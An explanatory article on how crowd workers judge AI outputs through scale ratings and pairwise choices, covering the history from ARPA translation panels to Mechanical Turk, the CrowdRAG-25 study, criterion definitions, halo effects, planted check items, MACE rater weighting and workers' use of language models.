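# Human evaluation of AI outputs by crowd workers: fixed-scale ratings and pairwise choices

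## How an evaluation is divided into microtasks

In a human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge what a model produces. To find out which of several language models writes better answers, a company or research group can collect outputs from each, divide the judging into thousands of small tasks and pay many people to do a few each. Many of these people are crowd workers, who find the work on an online platform and earn a set amount per task. Each task requires a short response, usually a score on a fixed scale or a choice between two outputs, and the researchers combine the responses into an overall judgment of the models.

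Much AI testing doesn't need crowd workers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions scored by a set rule, and a program can apply the rule when a question has one right answer. But a request to explain a tax law to a newcomer has many acceptable answers, and no answer key covers them all. The traditional workaround is to write one good answer, called the reference, and measure how much of its wording the model's output shares. BLEU, a score from machine translation, does this by matching short runs of words. With this method, a good answer scores badly if its wording differs from the reference.

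Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested how well scores based on similarity to a reference answer match crowd workers' judgments. Crowd workers had compared six answers on each topic in pairs. The researchers took the top-ranked answer as the reference, ordered the other five by similarity to it, and compared that order with the crowd's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlations ran from 0.09 to 0.34, depending on the score and the quality being judged. When only the order of the best and worst answers counted, the highest correlation was 0.477. BERTScore, one of the three scores, compares texts using a neural network's representation of the words, but in ordering all five answers it did worse than BLEU, which simply counts word overlap, on every quality except overall quality. Because the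 test treats the crowd's order as correct, it shows that these scores are a poor substitute for crowd judgments, but not whether those judgments were right.

An evaluation is divided into microtasks, which are small, self-contained units of paid online work. Here, each microtask is one judgment or a short batch of judgments on model outputs. A rater is a person who judges outputs, and a crowd worker is a rater recruited through an online work platform. An item is what the rater judges at one time, a prompt with either one or two outputs. The criterion is the quality being judged, such as fluency, correctness or helpfulness. A scale rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A short scale whose points have verbal labels is called a Likert scale. A pairwise choice is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, sometimes with a tie option or a degree of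 preference.

Raters can judge the same criterion by pairwise choice or on a fixed scale. Gienapp and colleagues used both formats to measure how deeply an answer covered its topic. In their main job, raters saw two answers and picked the one that explained things in more detail. In a smaller trial, raters saw one answer and placed it on a four-point scale from "very basic" to "very detailed".

Neither fixed-scale ratings nor pairwise choices dominate research. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 computational-linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 and found binary judgments (such as yes or no) in 26%, pairwise choices in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used several formats, and many used students or experts as raters. Developers also use the same kind of choices to train models, and Amazon advertised its crowd platform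 as a source of human feedback to "validate and retrain" them.

### From translation panels to Mechanical Turk

Machine translation researchers ran into the problem early, since a sentence can have many good translations. In 1992 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was funding three translation projects, had panels of professional translators grade the systems' output, using a metric modelled on a government standard for human translators. The panels did not last because experts in the right pair of languages could rarely spare a week or more, and those who came had great difficulty reaching a consensus, according to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994).

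ARPA's evaluators replaced the panel's overall grade with two narrower questions that any literate English speaker could answer. For adequacy, a rater read a professional translation in fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of each fragment's information appeared in the machine translation. For fluency, the same rater read the machine translation sentence by sentence, without seeing the professional translation, and judged whether it was good English. Both questions used a five-point scale. The evaluators converted each judgment *j* to (*j* − 1)/4 and averaged the results over each passage to get a score between 0 and 1.

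An evaluation in January 1994 had all the elements of microtask evaluation except the internet. Thirty raters, from high-school seniors to people in their sixties, each worked through a book of passages that a computer had assigned at random. They averaged 769 judgments each in one day, including a comprehension quiz.

Eight years later, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a supplier of language data at the University of Pennsylvania, specified how fast raters should work. Its *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002) allowed them an average of 30 seconds to score a segment, roughly a sentence, for both fluency and adequacy. Raters scored fluency from 5 ("Flawless English") to 1 ("Incomprehensible"), and adequacy by how much of the reference's meaning the segment conveyed, from "All" to "None". LDC wanted intuitive reactions and strongly discouraged pondering. At that speed, one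 rater's share of 2,630 segments would take about 22 hours. At least two raters saw each story.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in late 2005 as an online market for small jobs, offered a cheap way to find raters. The employer, or "requester", posted a form with questions, set a price, and chose how many different accounts should fill in each copy. Requesters could require workers to have a good record or pass a short test, and could refuse to pay for work they rejected.

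*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested this market on five language tasks that experts had already done, using texts written by people. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for overall tone on a scale from −100 to 100. On average, four workers' ratings had to be pooled to agree with the experts as well as a single expert did, though for fear even ten workers were not enough. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82. The study used only tasks answered by multiple choice or with a number within a fixed range, and most microtasks still take this form.

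*Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) applied the method to machine output. Experts had recently ranked translations from 11 German-to-English systems, and Callison-Burch put 200 screens of their task on Mechanical Turk. Each screen showed a source sentence, a human translation and five machine translations to rank. Five workers completed every screen for a total of $9.75, or about a cent per worker per screen. When two translations were compared (better, worse or tied), a single worker agreed with the experts 41% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Five workers' combined rankings agreed with the experts 53% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time, and the five workers matched that level once Callison-Burch gave more weight to the reliable ones. The workers' combined judgments also followed the experts' more closely than the automatic metric BLEU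 did.

Both results did a lot to make crowd judging respectable, and both depended on very low pay. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes as someone who relied on the platform for full-time work, and recalls that tasks were typically underpaid and that the site once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give September 30, 2026 as the date the site closed permanently. By then, requesters could use other platforms.

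### The CrowdRAG-25 job

Gienapp and colleagues hired their raters through the platform Prolific. Their dataset, CrowdRAG-25, concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer that cites what it found. Their judging job is a good example because they published nearly every number in it.

The job used 65 topics from a shared evaluation exercise for such systems. Each topic had six answers of about 250 words, three by hired writers and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each set of three consisted of a bulleted list, an essay and a news-style piece. Six answers make 15 pairs per topic, or 975 pairs across the 65 topics. The team entered 377 of these a second time with the two answers swapped, to see whether the order on the screen affected the choice, which brought the total to 1,352.

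For each pair of responses, a rater answered seven questions. The rater chose which response better answered the query, which was easier to follow, which had the more consistent style, which had broader coverage, which had more detailed coverage, which made clearer how different views fit together, and which was better overall. Raters could declare a tie on every question except the last.

The team packed the pairs into questionnaires of 15 and had five different raters complete each one:

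1,352 pairs × 7 questions × 5 raters = 47,320 judgments

The work was divided among 420 raters. All had English as their primary language, lived in a country where it is an official language, and had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99%. The average rater judged 16 pairs and the busiest judged 46. The team then combined each set of five answers into one verdict by a vote that gave more weight to raters whom a statistical model estimated to be competent. This weighting was useful because raw agreement was low.

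Raters earned $5.50 for each completed questionnaire, which took 25 minutes on average, or $13.20 an hour. The evaluation cost $3,672.54 in total, including pilot studies, platform fees and tax. That is just under 8 cents per judgment, of which the rater received about 5 cents.

Those 25 minutes covered 15 × 7 = 105 answers, so each answer took about 14 seconds. In their summary table, Gienapp and colleagues report about 0.6 minutes per judgment. This is inconsistent with their other figures, because at 36 seconds an answer, a questionnaire would take just over an hour and the hourly wage would be well under half of what they report.

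The fourteen seconds per question include reading time. A rater had 100 seconds per pair, and two answers of average length total about 540 words. To catch people who were clicking through, the team rejected any questionnaire that took less than ten minutes, a limit they based on a fast reader getting through 120 words in 20 seconds. At that speed, the two answers take 90 seconds to read, which leaves ten seconds for seven questions, so many raters probably skimmed.

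### What is gained and lost

Microtasks are fast and inexpensive. Workers finished one of the tasks that Snow and colleagues posted, 300 ratings of how similar two words are, within 11 minutes. Several people can also do the same microtask. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that about 30% of crowd workers' submissions are low quality, and describe the standard remedy of simpler tasks, repeated work, pooled answers and explicit checks.

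Pooling only helps with errors that differ from rater to rater. If most people prefer the more confident of two answers whether or not it is right, five raters will repeat the mistake that one would have made. To check for shared errors, Gienapp and colleagues had three experts from their own team judge the 30 pairs that the crowd found hardest to decide. They found no sign that the crowd as a whole had failed, but the experts could not judge these pairs reliably either, so the check provides little evidence about shared errors on ordinary pairs.

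Dividing an evaluation into microtasks also lets the requester control what each rater sees. The requester can remove the systems' names from the outputs, so that raters don't favour a familiar system, and assign items at random, so that no system gets all the harsh raters. In the ARPA evaluation, no book contained two translations of the same passage. LDC's software hid the reference translation until the rater had entered a fluency score, so that knowing the meaning would not influence the rater's judgment of the English. Such precautions reduce these effects but don't remove them. White and colleagues still found significant differences in the January 1994 scores due to the rater, the text, its subject area and its position in the book.

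Dividing an evaluation into microtasks can also leave some qualities unmeasured. Gienapp and colleagues started from a published list of ten qualities that a RAG answer should have, but dropped four of them for the microtasks. They left out factual correctness and consistency with external sources because raters would have had to compare each answer closely with its source documents. They left out two kinds of clarity because these depend on what the user needed to know, which the topics did not describe. As a result, 420 people compared answers from systems whose selling point is that they cite sources, but none of the seven questions was about whether those sources supported the answers.

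ARPA had made a similar trade-off thirty years earlier. Its first three evaluations also tested translation programs in use, by timing novice translators with and without the software and scoring their translations. This test was much closer to what a buyer would want to know, but White and colleagues report that the results mostly reflected the translator's skill and the design of the interface. ARPA dropped it so that it could measure the translation engine alone.

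Raters who judge an isolated output also lack a purpose of their own. Someone who asks a model a question has a reason for asking and some idea of what a useful reply would be. They can object, ask where a claim came from, or try the advice and come back. The CrowdRAG-25 raters received two finished texts on a topic someone else had chosen. They had 100 seconds for the pair and could not ask either author anything.

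## Defining the criteria and writing the instructions

An evaluation usually starts from a vague aim, such as finding out which model gives good answers. Crowd workers who have never spoken to the requester have to act on that aim within seconds. The requester therefore names a criterion, defines it, adds examples, and specifies the options workers can choose from.

The CrowdRAG-25 team turned each technical term into a question beginning "Which response". Logical coherence became "is easier to follow?" and broad coverage became "looks at more aspects of the topic?", so raters didn't have to learn what researchers mean by those terms. Rewording can also change the criterion. Internal consistency normally means that a text doesn't contradict itself, but Gienapp and colleagues asked which response "is clearer about how different views fit together?" An answer that presents a single view can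 be consistent and still lose on that question. Checking an answer against its sources is slow however the question is worded, so the team dropped the criteria that required it.

A criterion's definition can be short or long. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives several definitions of grammaticality, written for language models acting as judges but just as usable by people. Under the shortest, the judge considers only whether the text is grammatical. A fuller one includes an instruction to disregard content and meaning, and the most detailed lists kinds of error, such as wrong tenses and misspellings. Another version describes each point of a five-point scale. For example, a 4 means a few minor errors and a 2 means many severe ones.

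Even a simple question can be ambiguous. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes an example from Pradhan and colleagues: "Is there a dog in this image?" A worker may wonder whether the dog has to be a real animal, and whether half a dog or a wolf counts. Pradhan and colleagues suggest having workers look for such unclear cases first, so that the requester can add a few of them, with answers, to the instructions before the real work begins. Experts can also test the draft instructions by using them to judge the same items independently. If they often disagree, the instructions may need revising.

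Many research teams either don't write instructions for raters or don't publish them. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examined 677 papers with human evaluations from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2022. Only 202 (29.84%) included the instructions. Trained students found at least one defect in 77.09% of the instructions they examined, most often an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale. That figure probably overstates how often raters were confused, since the students also marked defects such as a failure to consider privacy. But some instructions were hard to apply. In one study, raters had to pick the better of two image captions, defined as the more "descriptive and/or figurative" one, with no rule for choosing between a descriptive caption and a figurative one.

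### One name, many qualities

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of single criteria. The papers used 204 names for these criteria. When the researchers grouped the criteria that seemed to measure the same thing, 71 remained. For example, papers that reported on "naturalness", "usability" and "clarity" had sometimes all measured clarity.

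Papers also used one term for different qualities, which was at least as bad. "Fluency" covered 15 qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria, and for 311 of the 478 evaluations the paper didn't give the question that raters answered. Fifty of the questions mixed two or more criteria, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. In chatbot research, nearly half of the "fluency" evaluations were really about grammaticality or naturalness, according to *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021). So two teams can both report that their model is more fluent even though one asked raters about grammar and the other asked about something else.

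The exact count of 71 is uncertain. When nine of the researchers independently classified the criteria in ten test papers, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They revised their scheme again before the final count but did not report another test. The low agreement also supports their complaint, because even specialists reading the papers could not agree on what raters had judged.

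*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extended the 71 criteria to a standard list of 111, using two further surveys of 60 papers each. QCET stands for Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy. The taxonomy sorts criteria by what a judge compares the output with: nothing, the input, a model answer, or something outside the system, such as a user trying to finish a task. It then separates qualities based on countable errors, such as spelling, from open-ended ones, such as fluency, and from features like complexity that may be good or bad depending on the purpose. Finally, it sorts criteria by whether they concern form, content or both.

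When Belz and colleagues classify an existing evaluation, they give the question that raters saw priority over the criterion's name in the paper. For example, one team asked raters, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" and reported the results as "naturalness." QCET classifies this criterion as native-speaker likeness. The two criteria differ because a native speaker could ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but the question would be unnatural in the middle of a recipe.

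QCET is more useful for comparing evaluations than for instructing raters. To keep criteria from overlapping, no definition uses the name of another criterion. As a result, QCET defines a more fluent system as one that produces more fluent output, which doesn't help a rater who doesn't know what fluency means. The list also needs updating. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to match the criteria in 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 to QCET, and added six that had no good match, including toxicity, bias, engagingness and empathy, for a total of 117. They also found that researchers who evaluate dialogue systems now ask about fluency much less often, probably because nearly all recent models write fluently.

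### Instructions for weighing one quality against another

OpenAI used a labelling form with both broad and narrow questions to evaluate InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes the form. About 40 contractors screened by OpenAI scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and recorded whether it had each of eleven attributes. Some attributes were failures at the task, such as ignoring the instruction or making up facts. Others concerned content, such as violence, harmful advice or a moral judgment. After scoring all the outputs for a prompt, the contractor ranked them from best to worst.

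In an earlier form, OpenAI asked contractors whether the output was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These were easier to answer, but seven of the eleven attributes they covered turned up too rarely to show significant differences between models.

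The contractors also needed to know how to choose when good qualities conflicted. OpenAI's instructions explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with lists of examples, and for most tasks put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. A much more helpful output could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, contractors were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. When they labelled training data, however, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first, so the same contractor could correctly rank the same two outputs in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions.

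A guideline published with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, deals with overlapping criteria by assigning each fault to just one. If a user asks for a table and gets a bulleted list, the rater should count this under correctness and completeness, as a failure to follow instructions, and not as poor formatting. Irrelevant detail counts against clarity, and missing information against completeness. A rater may prefer a response for its length only when two responses are tied on everything else. Small typos should matter only if they make the text hard to read or the responses otherwise look equally good.

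These rules keep raters from penalising one fault twice, but they take time to learn. Elangovan and colleagues warn that guidelines too detailed to remember can slow raters down and reduce their agreement. This is a bigger problem for crowd workers who may do only one batch than for a trained team.

Short instructions can also be hard to follow. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison. They defined helpfulness and verbosity in ordinary language, but then asked which answer better matched the preference vector (0.7071, 0.7071). The equal numbers mean that the two qualities count equally, and the researchers could have written that instead.

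### Several questions and the halo effect

A requester can avoid such trade-offs by asking about each quality separately. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) argue for this by comparing two answers to a question about smelly gym shoes. One offers two remedies in two sentences, and the other gives seven tips with explanations. Someone who wants detail may prefer the long answer and someone in a hurry the short one, but a vote for the "better" answer doesn't record why. Work by Hosking and colleagues suggests that a single overall question may also give too little weight to factual errors.

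Zhang and colleagues collected separate scores for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, and gave the human raters graded examples. The separate scores showed a difference between models that one overall score would have hidden. When the scores were averaged over human raters and two automated judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first on helpfulness and completeness, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 came first on understandability and harmlessness, often by a small margin.

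Separate questions only help if raters judge each quality independently. The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgments of individual qualities. With language models, that impression may well come from the writing, because people tend to believe text that is easy to read. A rater who likes how an answer reads may then rate it higher for correctness, coverage and everything else, and in the extreme case all the questions would measure the same opinion.

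CrowdRAG-25 allows a partial test, since each rater answered all seven questions about a pair. Gienapp and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how closely the combined verdicts on each criterion matched those on every other. The mean was 0.37. The lowest value was 0.18, between ease of following and breadth of coverage, and the highest was 0.57, between breadth and depth of coverage.

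They take this as a sign that raters told the qualities apart, and to some extent it is. A complete halo effect would make all the correlations high, and breadth and depth would be expected to go together anyway. But a correlation of 0.4 could come from a halo effect or from answers that really are good in several ways at once. Each verdict also combines the votes of five raters. If those raters formed different first impressions, their halo effects would partly cancel out, leaving the correlations lower than they would be for a single rater.

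A better test compares workers who judge all the criteria together with workers who judge them one at a time. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports this comparison for two kinds of text, reviews and profiles. Workers gave more similar scores across criteria when they judged them all at once. This is good evidence of a halo effect in crowd work, because real links between the qualities would affect both groups' scores.

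Crowd workers also seem more prone to it than experts. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes a 2010 study in which Mechanical Turk workers' scores for overall quality followed their scores for linguistic quality much more closely than experts' did. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports a modest difference in SummEval, a dataset of news summaries scored on four criteria. The average correlation between criteria was 0.543 for crowd workers and 0.438 for experts.

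The halo effect can't account for most of the gap between crowd and expert scores in SummEval, although the paper gives it as the cause. If the paper were right, the crowd's scores should at least have followed the experts' overall opinion of each summary, but the correlation between the two groups' overall scores was only 0.068.

Replacing the raters with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) found that when automated judges score one quality, other qualities also influence the score.

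The obvious remedy is to give each rater only one criterion, but this is expensive. If seven raters each answered one of the CrowdRAG-25 questions, all seven would need to read both answers. Reading takes up most of the time, so the job would take more than six times as much rater time. A cheaper precaution is to put a reminder in the question. In one of QCET's sample questions, raters choose the text with the fewest spelling errors "looking at their form only and ignoring their content/meaning". However, raters can't always ignore an impression when asked to.

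### Fixed criteria or free preference

The main argument for fixed criteria is that they let readers compare results from teams that ask the same question with the same definition. They also let a developer check whether a new model has improved on a known weakness. Without a definition, raters decide for themselves how much each quality matters. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that this makes answers more varied when a question mixes several criteria, and asking which response is better overall may mix all of them.

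The argument for letting raters decide what "better" means is that nobody can list in advance everything people value in an answer. The QCET taxonomy lends this some support, because it draws on two decades of evaluations but has no separate entries for engagingness or empathy. Social and ethical criteria such as bias are also missing, but those were deliberately left to other taxonomies.

Fixed rules can also keep raters from acting on a real preference. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, a rater who finds long answers tiresome can favor the shorter response only if the two are otherwise tied, though a user with the same taste might well choose it anyway. OpenAI relied partly on its contractors' judgment because prompts often left the user's intention unclear. It acknowledged that the contractors could misread that intention, since they were not the users who wrote the prompts.

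## Recruiting, checking and paying the raters

Requesters will probably never meet the raters who apply their criteria. They can judge each rater only by the platform's record of past work, the results of any tests built into the job, and the answers themselves.

Much of the research on crowd judging used Mechanical Turk, and nobody can repeat it there now. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, according to a notice above Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, and closed the site on September 30. Requesters had until October 30 to approve finished work and can look up their records until January 28, 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific are among the companies that now recruit people for this kind of work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical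 Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

### Filters, tests and training

The easiest check is to filter workers by their records. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) accepted anyone in the United States with more than 50 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. The CrowdRAG-25 team required 500 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. Some requesters on Mechanical Turk admitted only "Master Workers", a group that Amazon selected. An approval rate shows how often earlier requesters accepted someone's work on any kind of task, so a person with a perfect rate from transcribing receipts may still be a poor judge of essays.

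A qualification test comes closer to measuring the skill the task requires. Workers for *TuringAdvice* (2020) compared a model's advice on personal problems with advice written by people. They had to pass an entrance exam, received feedback and earned at least $15 an hour. Gienapp and colleagues paid applicants for their writing job to write a trial answer, which the team read before hiring anyone. They set no such test for the 420 raters, and they suggest that stricter screening could have made the judging more cost-efficient.

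Training in crowd jobs rarely goes beyond reading the instructions. For *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), workers saw examples and a description of the text that deserved each rating, then ticked boxes to confirm they had read them. Data-labelling companies can demand much more. A journalist who signed up with Scale AI had to follow 43 pages of directions, including one to label leggings but not tights, according to Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023).

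### Planted items

Requesters also hide test items among the real ones. The simplest kind has an obvious answer, and the requester discards the work of anyone who gets it wrong. *COMPASS* (2022) describes a 2019 study by Ippolito and colleagues, who included one such question in every eleven in a story-writing evaluation and found that ordinary Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance on these questions.

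Quality ratings rarely have an obvious answer, so a requester may test for consistency instead. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to score German-to-English translations from 0 to 100 by how well they conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. One group read the translations and another heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. About 20 of the 100 translations in each task were included to check the workers. Some were exact repeats of translations the worker had already scored, and others were copies that the researchers had damaged by swapping in random words. A careful rater should give a repeat about the same score as before and a damaged copy a clearly lower one. For each worker, the researchers tested whether the score changes differed between repeats and damaged copies, using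 a significance threshold of *p* < 0.05. They also looked for tasks finished implausibly fast, sliders that never moved and identical scores throughout.

| Version | Workers | Workers who passed | Judgments collected | Judgments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 225 | 42 (about 19%) | 23,300 | 4,600 |
| Audio | 242 | 48 (about 20%) | 26,100 | 5,300 |

Some of the four in five crowd workers who failed may have been conscientious, because with only about 20 plants, a careful rater whose scores vary a little can fail. The test also passes some careless raters, since up to one in twenty people who score at random will pass by luck. If nearly all the 183 workers who failed the text version were scoring at random, nine or ten of the 42 who passed may have been too, though the checks on speed and sliders would have caught some of them. Other studies, with other tests, report far less bad work.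 *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets whose creators had marked 19 of 123 raters (15%) and 40 of 207 (19%) as spammers.

Passing the test also didn't mean a worker could judge translation well. The comparison included a human translator as one of the "systems", and the workers who passed ranked that translator last in both versions. Haq and colleagues link this to earlier findings that crowd workers prefer literal translations and mark down a human one that departs from the reference. Using planted items to remove workers who aren't reading can't correct a preference that careful readers share.

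### How MACE weighs raters

Some bad work gets past these checks, and when a simple majority decides, as it did among the three raters per item in *TuringAdvice*, a careless rater counts as much as a careful one. Gienapp and colleagues weighted their raters' votes with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a model introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013). MACE was designed for requesters who know neither the right answers nor which raters are good, when knowing either would let them work out the other.

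MACE is based on a deliberately crude picture of how people answer. Every item has one true answer. A rater who is trying always gives it, and a rater who isn't trying picks an option out of habit, whatever the item. Each rater *j* therefore has a reliability θ, the probability of trying on any given item, and a habit ξ, the probability of picking each option when not trying. If the true answer is *t*, the probability that the rater answers *a* is

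P(*a* | *t*) = θ × [*a* = *t*] + (1 − θ) × ξ(*a*)

where the bracket is 1 when *a* is the true answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose raters A, B and C each choose the better output, left or right, in ten pairs. A and B agree on eight pairs, choosing left for four and right for four, and disagree on the other two. C clicks "left" every time. Nobody knows the true answers, so the calculation starts from a guess and improves it in rounds.

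1. Assume that everyone tries half the time and otherwise picks a side at random. Each rater is then right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
2. Estimate the true answers. Where all three chose left, the odds in favour of left are 0.75³ to 0.25³, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. Where the vote was two to one, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75% for the majority's choice.
3. Re-estimate the raters. Someone who gave the true answer was trying with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two-thirds, so each new θ is two-thirds of the average probability that the rater's answers were true. A and B rise to 0.52. C falls to 0.42, because A and B together outvoted C four times. C's estimated habit becomes "always left".
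4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new values. After the second round A and B are at 0.57 and C is at 0.25. C would have clicked "left" whatever the truth was, so C's answers count for less each time. From this starting point A and B settle at about 0.77 and C at zero.

| Pairs | A | B | C | Probability that left is better, first round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | left | left | left | 96% | 98% |
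| 4 | right | right | left | 25% | 2% |
| 1 | left | right | left | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | right | left | left | 75% | 50% |

On the two pairs where A and B disagree, a majority vote gives "left" both times because of C's habit of choosing left. MACE assigns 50% to each answer, which is reasonable when two equally reliable raters disagree. A requester can have the software leave such items blank. This example has too little data to estimate whether A or B is the better judge, but a real job would provide more evidence because each rater overlaps with many others. The published version also runs from 100 random starting points and keeps the result that best fits the answers.

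Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of the tasks that Snow and colleagues had posted, for which expert answers existed. The reliability estimates from its best version correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each rater got right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's simple agreement with the others. The final answers improved less, because majority voting already leaves little room for improvement when most raters are good. Compared with majority voting, MACE raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 on one task and from 0.93 to 0.94 on another, and tied at 0.99 on the third.

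### Spammers and dissenters

Those tasks had right answers, but a question such as "which response is better overall?" may not. When it doesn't, a method like MACE can't easily distinguish a rater with unusual taste from one who isn't trying.

Fleisig and colleagues tested how often this happens on two datasets, a set of harmful-language ratings and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers' opinions about their work. They scored every rater with MACE and two other agreement-based methods, removed the lowest scorers, and checked whether these were the known spammers. On the harmful-language data, MACE did slightly better than removing nobody when it removed only the bottom few percent. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Removing raters beyond about the lowest 5% moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters.

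Real spammers do not answer very randomly. Most gave answers with much the same spread as everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. Someone who always clicks the most common option agrees with many other raters and can easily score better than a sincere rater with a minority view.

Gienapp and colleagues removed far more than 5%. Besides weighting the votes, they tested how agreement changed without roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of their raters, and it more than doubled. But Hovy and colleagues point out that dropping the people who agree least always raises agreement, however good their work was, until only one person is left. They recommend weighting raters instead. Weighting loses less information, but it still reduces the influence of a minority, so it suits questions about spelling better than questions about taste.

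### Crowd workers and teachers

Some researchers concluded that checks were not enough and that the work needed different people. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories written by people and by a language model. Only the teachers could tell them apart. The workers' ratings improved when they saw a human-written story beside the generated one. The researchers also surveyed 45 papers on open-ended generation and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their crowd tasks, so readers couldn't judge how serious the problem was in those studies.

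This result is dated in one respect, since the models of 2021 wrote much worse stories than current ones do. Later work is mixed on the gap between crowds and experts. Haq and colleagues' workers also failed to recognise the human translation as the best one. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, which long relied on crowd workers to judge translations into English, changed its procedures to favour professional translators after studies found that professionals noticed differences the crowd missed. But the experts who rechecked CrowdRAG-25's hardest pairs could not settle them either, though they chose "no difference" more often than crowd workers, who tended to avoid it. Expertise seems to help much more with finding subtle faults than with choosing between two competent answers that differ mainly in style.

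### Raters who use language models

Since 2023, requesters have also had to ask whether a person is doing the judging. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes two experiments on Prolific. In the first, 161 workers summarised scientific abstracts without being told to use or avoid AI. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before such tools existed and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used it to estimate that 33% to 35% of the workers' summaries were machine-written, depending on how they counted. Workers' behaviour supported the estimate, as the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted in text and 9% of those from other workers. The Next Web reports that an earlier study on Mechanical Turk estimated the share at up to 46%.

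The second experiment tested ways to prevent this with 720 workers. With no restrictions, the estimated share was 27.6%. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image so they could not copy it, the share fell to 15.9%. A politer request to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference. Asking workers afterwards was also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose summaries showed clear signs of AI use admitted to it.

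The preventive measures had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Blocking copy and paste removed one of the best clues for catching those who cheated anyway. The image trick is less effective now because models can easily read images.

If raters copy a model's verdicts, the requester pays for human judgments but receives automated ones. This is harder to detect than using a model to write summaries, because a classifier can look for traces in a summary, while a rating is only a click. Quality checks may even favour raters who copy. A capable model will notice a deliberately damaged translation, and raters who copy the same model will agree with one another, so MACE would tend to rate them as reliable.

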